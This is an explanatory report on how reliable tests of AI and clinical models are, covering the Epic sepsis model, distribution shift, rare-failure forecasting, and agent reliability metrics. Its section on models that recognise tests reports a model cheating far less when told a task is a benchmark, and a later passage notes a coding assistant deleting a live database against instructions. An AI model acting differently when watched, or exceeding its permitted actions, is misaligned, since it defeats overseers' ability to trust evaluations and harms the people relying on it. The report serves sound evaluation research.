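Very small strata can also make a system look more accurate than it is, especially if developers use them to choose between versions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for repairing image classifiers and chose the best settings by average accuracy across groups, some of which had only a handful of examples. The chosen models scored well above their final test results on those examples. When a group has two examples, a long enough search will find a model that gets both right by chance.

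### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the program using data from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's report on the debate over the program.

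Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on their own hospital's records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The program's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without sepsis, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

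At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the program detected 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it detected, 183 had not received timely antibiotics and were the ones an alert could have helped most.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms for doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It would, but it would also make the program miss even more cases, and it would not change the AUROC.

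The new hospital was only one reason for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A buyer who had written down what counted as a right answer would have seen the problem before comparing scores.

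Comparisons that keep the program and the definition fixed are better evidence of distribution shift. In a study of nine hospitals in one network, the program did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish in sicker patients.

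In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. It outperformed the first version at all four, where the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version's AUROC still varied a good deal between systems, from 0.82 to 0.92, but was broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found internally.

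| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count by then, because the program can't score such patients reliably. If those patients count as misses, Michigan's sensitivity drops from 60% to about 42%.

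Wong and colleagues also checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major ones beyond those that followed the groups' sepsis rates. They think the program works better on infections patients already have when they arrive than on those that begin in hospital. An evaluator who stratified only by demographic group would have missed that difference.

The researchers could not run a fully silent trial because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. The study's definition of sepsis required orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. The alerts could therefore have caused some patients to be counted as having sepsis, making the program look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which is some evidence against this.

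According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the better, second version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Rankings are steadier than error rates

Held-out tests can still help buyers compare models, because scores tend to fall for every model on new data and the better models usually stay ahead. When Recht's team built a new test set for ImageNet, the order of the models barely changed. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) also reports that each percentage point gained on the old test set brought more than a point on the new one. Later researchers found the same close relationship between old and new scores on many other datasets and named it "accuracy on the line". If this relationship holds, the model with the best held-out score will usually be the best one for the buyer's setting as well.

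A buyer who uses a held-out test to choose the better model still won't know how often that model will fail in use. Suppose two models score 90% and 94% on the test, then 78% and 84% in use. The test ranked them correctly, but the better model's error rate rose from 6% to 16%. A bank that had planned for a 6% error rate would face more than two and a half times as many errors as it expected.

Models with higher held-out accuracy can do worse on data that differs from their training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on handwritten digits whose colours usually indicated the right answer, then tested them on digits where colour was a weaker clue. When some training labels were wrong and the models had learned every label, including the wrong ones, those with higher held-out accuracy did worse on the new digits. With clean labels, or when training stopped early, models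 with higher held-out accuracy also did better on the new digits.

One method estimates accuracy on new data without labels by measuring how often pairs of models agree. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that it worked almost perfectly until the data contained misleading clues of this kind, and then agreement was higher than accuracy.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that appears in the training data but reflects no real connection. An X-ray program might learn to associate a disease with a marking that one hospital puts on its images, and then miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that averages over new data conceal many failures like this.

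The team, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used six datasets: chest X-rays, tumour slides, wildlife photographs, online comments and two collections of everyday objects. For each, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models on data from some sources and tested them on data from another. The X-ray models, for example, were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. Their accuracy on the new source, measured over all the new X-rays, had a strong positive correlation (0.86) with their accuracy on the old sources.

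A search program called OODSelect then looked for a subset of the new cases where that correlation was as negative as possible. It found 55,000 X-rays, about three-quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. The researchers confirmed this on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified cases showed almost no correlation, so the program had not just selected the hard cases.

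The study's best-known result is that the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up between 6% and 75% of the data, depending on the dataset. The 6% comes from models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, and the 75% comes from the X-rays. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, put the result more strongly in Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation shows only that models with higher original accuracy tended to do worse on the subset. It doesn't show that the best model came last, and 75% is not the share of patients whom any model misdiagnosed.

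Two hypothetical models show how a trend can reverse in three-quarters of the cases and still be positive overall.

| | Accuracy on original data | On 75% of new cases | On the other 25% | On all new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Model B | 85% | 69% | 75% | 70.5% |

Model B is slightly worse than Model A on most of the new cases but much better on the rest, so its average accuracy is higher. A hospital might reasonably choose Model B. But if nearly all of the hospital's patients resembled the cases where Model B is worse, Model A would be the better choice, and the hospital could not tell this from the averages.

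This limits the defence of held-out testing but does not refute it, because OODSelect deliberately searches for the subsets where rankings fail, and a real deployment may look nothing like them. The researchers also tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and had no specific training on these datasets. The rankings of these models held even on the selected subsets, with correlations of 0.62 or more, although some of the models may have seen the public images before.

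Buyers should therefore compare the candidates within each stratum as well as overall, but it is hard to know which strata to use. The X-ray records showed that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions around the lungs, but most datasets have no such records. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) offers a partial solution. A trained model's answers change more easily under a small disturbance when a case doesn't fit the shortcut the model has learned, so these cases can be identified without group labels. On Waterbirds, a standard test in which a bird's background is a misleading clue to its type, retraining with more weight on such cases raised accuracy in the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%.

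### Leaked test questions

A test can also mislead when the system has already seen the answers. Cases from the bank's own recent logs are fairly safe from this, provided the vendor does not train on them. Public benchmarks may end up in a system's training data, which is why NIST launched AITE, its closed testing programme, in July 2026.

NIST runs every submitted model on the same private data with the same scoring. It protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but not secret material. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests.

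The first three tasks use vision-language models to analyse images. One concerns controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. The other two are curating variants in the human genome and recognising events in public-safety video.

Keeping test data secret prevents memorisation but not distribution shift, because secrecy does not change where the data came from. On its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* site, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. An organisation could learn how leading models perform on its own population by submitting cases from its deployment to AITE, but NIST is accepting very few additional tests for now.

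### Models that recognise a test

The bank's fraud program processes a test payment the same way as a real one. Advanced language models may handle tests and real work differently, because they can often detect from the wording or setting that a task is artificial. Detecting a test makes the score misleading only if it changes what the model does.

Anthropic, a US developer of language models, checked whether its Claude Mythos 5.2 made different choices when it was aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company's review linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

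One small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. If Fable 5.2 sometimes suspected a test even without the line, its cheating rate in real use could be higher than 34%.

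Suppose an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of the test cases, its measured cheating rate will be about 10%. Running ten times as many cases would narrow the confidence interval around 10% without bringing the estimate closer to the 34% rate for cases it doesn't recognise as tests.

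Evaluators can run the same task with and without such cues, as peralice did, and treat a large difference as a sign that the test score is too high. They can also build tests from records of real work. A silent trial is less useful for agents than for the fraud program, because an agent's later steps depend on the effects of its earlier ones, which a silent trial prevents.

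## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a well-chosen test set may be too small to contain a rare failure. A test with no failures still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, and for some systems an evaluator can also measure how close each test case came to failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. Its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

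(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a system has no failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A chatbot that gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 tests could still give them 0.3% of the time. At a million uses a day, that would be 3,000 dangerous answers.

The rule also shows how large a test has to be. Suppose the bank with 10 million payments a day worries that its fraud program might occasionally crash and let a payment through unchecked. To be 95% confident that this happens no more than once a day on average, the bank would have to run 30 million test payments without a crash. For 99% confidence, it would need about 46 million. One crash during the test would raise the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two would raise it to about 6.3/n.

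Rewordings of the same few questions add little to n, because they are not independent cases.

### Test mileage for driverless cars

Road deaths are rare per mile, so it takes a great deal of driving to show that a car seldom causes them. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated the distance needed in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

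When Kalra and Paddock did their study, Google's self-driving test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone.

Waymo has since passed that figure, mostly by carrying passengers. It had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) and more than 300 million by late October (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*).

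That total does not by itself show that the cars meet the human death rate. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies in them. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million.

The calculation also assumes that the same system drove all the miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT quoted by Sataua, cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. The fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If a major update arrived every quarter, the newest version would never have driven more than about 50 million miles. Even without a death, the upper bound for that version would be 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

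Miles driven in one setting are weak evidence of how safely a system drives in another. A fleet can drive a huge number of miles on city streets while encountering few closed freeway lanes. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. A year later, the state barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction zone that was closed to traffic. Nobody was hurt.

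Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far at its current pace, and a safer fleet would need longer because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate no higher than the human one.

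Aerospace engineers faced this problem much earlier. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) regrets that the RAND report does not mention earlier analyses by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion failure-free test hours, or about 340,000 years.

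### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

From a test drive without a failure, an evaluator learns little more than the number of miles driven. An evaluator can learn more from a language model because its answers to the same query vary. The model may refuse a query on one try and give a dangerous answer on another, and the evaluator can measure the probability of the dangerous answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It is the probability that one sampled answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. From the elicitation probabilities of a small set of test queries, they forecast three quantities for the n queries that the model will meet in deployment:

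- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The forecast has four steps.

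1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, so a line through the scores can never predict a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each is. The i-th highest of m scores is assumed to be one that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would reach.
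4. Fit a straight line to those ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share on the other.

If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the line is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q) = 1/n, and

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b) / a

Converting Q back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst-query risk, p = exp(−exp(−Q)). Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q with the sign of b reversed, which gives badly wrong answers unless b is close to zero.

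### A worked extrapolation

Suppose an evaluator tests 999 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the tenth-riskiest has one of 0.01%, and the eight between them lie exactly on the line through those two. The riskiest query then represents one query in 1,000, and the tenth-riskiest represents one in 100. The line has a = −8.00 and b = −22.38.

For a deployment of 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q = −(11.51 − 22.38) / (−8.00) = −1.36. That corresponds to an elicitation probability of 2.1%.

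| One query in | Source | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Tenth-highest test score | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | Highest test score | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Forecast | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | Forecast | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | Forecast | −1.07 | 5.4% |

With the wrong sign, the formula would give 98.6% instead of 2.1%. An evaluator can catch this mistake by entering n = 1,000, which should return the 0.1% from the test.

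Many slightly less risky queries add to the worst query's 2.1% risk. If the line holds, the riskiest 1% of the 100,000 queries would together have about a 40% chance of producing at least one bad answer, even if the model answered each only once.

The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the line passed through 0.2% at one query in 1,000 instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%. If it passed through 0.05%, the forecast would fall to 0.6%, so a fourfold range in the test becomes a tenfold range in the forecast.

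### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method against known results, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each) were to answer with a particular harmful sentence. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

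For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which assumes the scores of all queries follow a bell curve. That curve depends mostly on the many ordinary queries, while the straight line depends only on the ten riskiest. The table gives the average error of both methods in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal model |
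|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

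The other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by an average of at least about 3.4 powers of ten, or roughly 2,500-fold, because the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten and the remaining 72% were each wrong by at most one. A developer who released a model because the forecast was ten times below its safety limit would still be taking a considerable risk. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten.

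The method did better on less extreme probabilities. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many sets of instructions. The method predicted the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. However, a model's choice between two written options may not reliably predict what it does in open-ended work.

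These deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the test. A popular chatbot answers billions of queries, so a developer who tests 1,000 of them would have to extend the line several thousand times further than anyone has checked.

### Importance sampling

The forecasts require an elicitation probability for every test query, and that probability can be too small to measure by asking repeatedly. If a query gets a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, there is a 95% chance that 500 tries will produce none. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by calculating the probability of one exact sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but leaves out the many other ways the model could word the same dangerous information.

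Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how many failures testers miss when they try each request only once. They put 313 harmful requests to five models, without any jailbreak, and had another language model judge the answers. They compared each model's most predictable answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
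|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column counts a request if Llama-3.1-8B gives at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so 74.0% is the share of requests that meet this threshold, not the share of answers that are harmful. Even a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers matters when millions of people use a model.

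The paper illustrates this with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. In a footnote, it treats the chance of at least one harmful answer a day as 1. That is the expected number of harmful answers a day, but the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

These results depend heavily on the automatic judge's accuracy. By the same arithmetic, if the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer, even for a model that never gave one. But if all 17.9% of the requests flagged for Olmo-3-7B were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the judge's error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. False alarms at that rate could not explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge makes more mistakes on that model's answers.

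Sampling 10,000 answers to 313 requests takes more than 3 million answers per model. Importance sampling reduces the work by drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. Let P(x) be the original model's probability of giving answer x, and A(x) the altered copy's. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The elicitation probability is the sum of P(x)h(x) over all possible answers, and multiplying and dividing by A(x) leaves it unchanged:

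Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ A(x) × [P(x) / A(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the altered copy, with each harmful answer weighted by P(x)/A(x). The evaluator therefore samples k answers from the copy, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by k.

Suppose there is only one possible harmful answer. The original model gives it once in 10,000 tries, and the altered copy gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the copy then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If the evaluator samples the copy 500 times, about 250 answers will be harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. If the evaluator sampled the original model 500 times instead, they would most likely get no harmful answers.

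The altered copy must be able to give every harmful answer that the original can. If it almost never gives some of them, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high because a single answer has an enormous weight. Angell and colleagues therefore chose among many altered copies to keep the estimates stable. Their estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

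That comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates. When 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful answer, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a harmful answer runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also excludes requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. Some of the estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, are far below what ordinary sampling could detect.

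Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk. The researchers had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the riskiest rewording. An evaluator who tests only one wording could greatly underestimate the risk from ordinary users who word the same request differently.

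More precise elicitation probabilities can also improve forecasts for new queries. The researchers estimated them for 30% of the reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst-case risk among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups.

Outside evaluators often cannot use the technique because making the altered copies requires access to the model's internal numbers. For a closed model, usually only the developer has that access, even when other companies pay to use the model.

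### Rare kinds of query

Both forecasting studies assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who change their wording after each refusal break that assumption. Forecasts can also fail in ordinary use, even when the assumption holds. If a dangerous kind of query makes up 0.1% of the total, a random test of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 100. If the test contains none, its highest scores come from other kinds of query, and extending the line through those scores will not reveal the danger.

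In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the straight-line forecast on real messages, marked as toxic, that people had sent to chatbots. They measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

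In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, the forecasts were more often too high. The mathematical analysis by Schwarzer and Niekum helps explain the difference. Chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the line's forecast too high, while kinds of query missing from the test make it too low. If the true relationship is a curve instead of a line, the error can go either way. The queries about chemical and biological substances all came from one model following one set of instructions, so they probably included fewer unexpected kinds of query than real conversations do.

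An evaluator can reduce the danger by stratifying the test, as the bank did with telephone transfers, and making a separate forecast for each kind of query. This works only for kinds of query that someone has thought of.

### Training a model so that its failures can be forecast

If the riskiest test queries carry little information about the riskiest deployment queries, a better formula will not help, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small group that represented the test and a large group that represented deployment. They forecast the highest risk scores in the large group from the small one, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

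A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, for example if its failures on the test tasks rise to match those in deployment. In an early run, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure on new tasks rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers then restricted training to adjustments that would lower a task's risk score.

In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest, so the test group usually contained none. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold, which makes the typical error about 8 times smaller. Training also greatly reduced the chance of a leak.

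The second experiment used an agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, which most layouts did not contain. The new method reduced the squared error of the forecasts 14-fold, but ordinary training to perform the task better reduced it just as much. The new method did better only after the researchers corrected both sets of forecasts for their average bias. It then reduced the error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

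For the real toxic prompts, the researchers used a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible. It cut the squared error to about a third and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The method needs many scored tasks during training, so it is most useful to a developer who must later make many forecasts from small tests.

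Training a model against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. In the password experiment, the score covered only the first word of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, 388 replies leaked the password, and afterwards none did. By the rule of three, the trained model could still leak it in up to about 1 reply in 2,700.

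## Testing the whole system with its users

The product that customers use may call a model dozens of times for one task, pass its output to other software and leave a person to act on the result. The product's failure rate can therefore be much higher or lower than the model's failure rate on single answers.

### Repeated attempts and long tasks

Suppose an agent completes a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds five times in a row, written pass^5, is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts, written pass@5, is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can run the agent's code and throw away the failures, while pass^5 matters to an airline whose agent issues refunds, because every attempt takes effect.

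Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To do so 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

Both calculations assume independent errors. An average of 70% over many tasks could come from either of these agents:

| Agent | Average success | Five successes in five tries | At least one in five |
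|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 70% chance on every task | 70% | 17% | 99.8% |
| Always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Real agents fall in between. If a is the average success rate and B is the variance of the success rate across tasks, the chance that an agent succeeds twice in a row on the same randomly chosen task is a² + B. The more the tasks differ in difficulty, the more a² underestimates the chance of repeated success. An agent that always fails on the same tasks is also easier to manage, since its owner can give those tasks to someone else.

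Errors within a task tend to cluster too. An agent that misreads a customer's request may take 40 wrong steps because of that one mistake. For a given average error rate per step, clustering leaves more tasks free of errors than the 37% calculated by multiplying. An agent may also notice a mistake and undo it. But an error rate measured on short tasks will be too low for long ones if the agent gradually loses track of its instructions. Running whole tasks and counting how many succeed is safer than multiplying per-step success rates.

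### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car safety to measure what an average success rate leaves out. They define twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency (four metrics) is how far repeated runs of a task produce the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and similar costs.
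- Robustness (three) is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability (three) is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety (two) covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

For outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times and records p̂, the share of runs that succeed:

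outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that fails every task in every run therefore scores 1, so the metric means little without the agent's accuracy. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task should score 0.16, but with five runs per task it will average about 0.33, because a few runs often agree by luck. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

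Prompt robustness compares accuracy on reworded instructions with accuracy on the originals:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks, up to a maximum of 1

This ratio can hide changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1.

The safety score multiplies frequency by severity, much as a risk calculation does:

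safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent with low-severity violations in 8% of tasks gets the same score, 0.98, as an agent with high-severity violations in 2%. Few companies would treat the two agents as equal if the high-severity violation were deleting a company's live database, as Replit's coding assistant did in 2025 despite instructions forbidding it. A tester who knows how much damage each kind of violation does should use those figures instead of the points. Rabanser and colleagues do keep safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a rare disaster.

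The Princeton researchers tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates customers asking an airline to change bookings or issue refunds. The team ran each task five times, reworded it in five ways, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports early results from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The published version of the study covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

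Over those two years, reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it was no better at indicating which tasks they had failed.

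Part of the reliability score rises automatically with accuracy. The overall score measures predictability as 1 minus the Brier score. An agent that always states its true average success rate gets 0.75 on this measure if that rate is 50% and 0.91 if it is 90%, even if it is no better at spotting its own failures. The small gain in reliability is more striking because higher accuracy alone would raise the score.

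Wrong answer keys can distort these measurements. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher on these tasks than on the full set, and so was predictability for almost every agent. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, presumably because a wrong key can mark the same answer wrong every time, which still counts as consistent.

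With only 26 tasks, an accuracy of 70% could have a margin of error as large as 18 points. The study also used one agent design per benchmark and had a language model judge the violations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the software that runs them and the judge. The broad finding that accuracy and reliability improve at different rates is probably better supported than any comparison between two models in the study.

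### Failures on easy questions

Models also answer inconsistently on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the scoring required them to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, and the best scored 92%. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%, so they could solve these problems but did not do so every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

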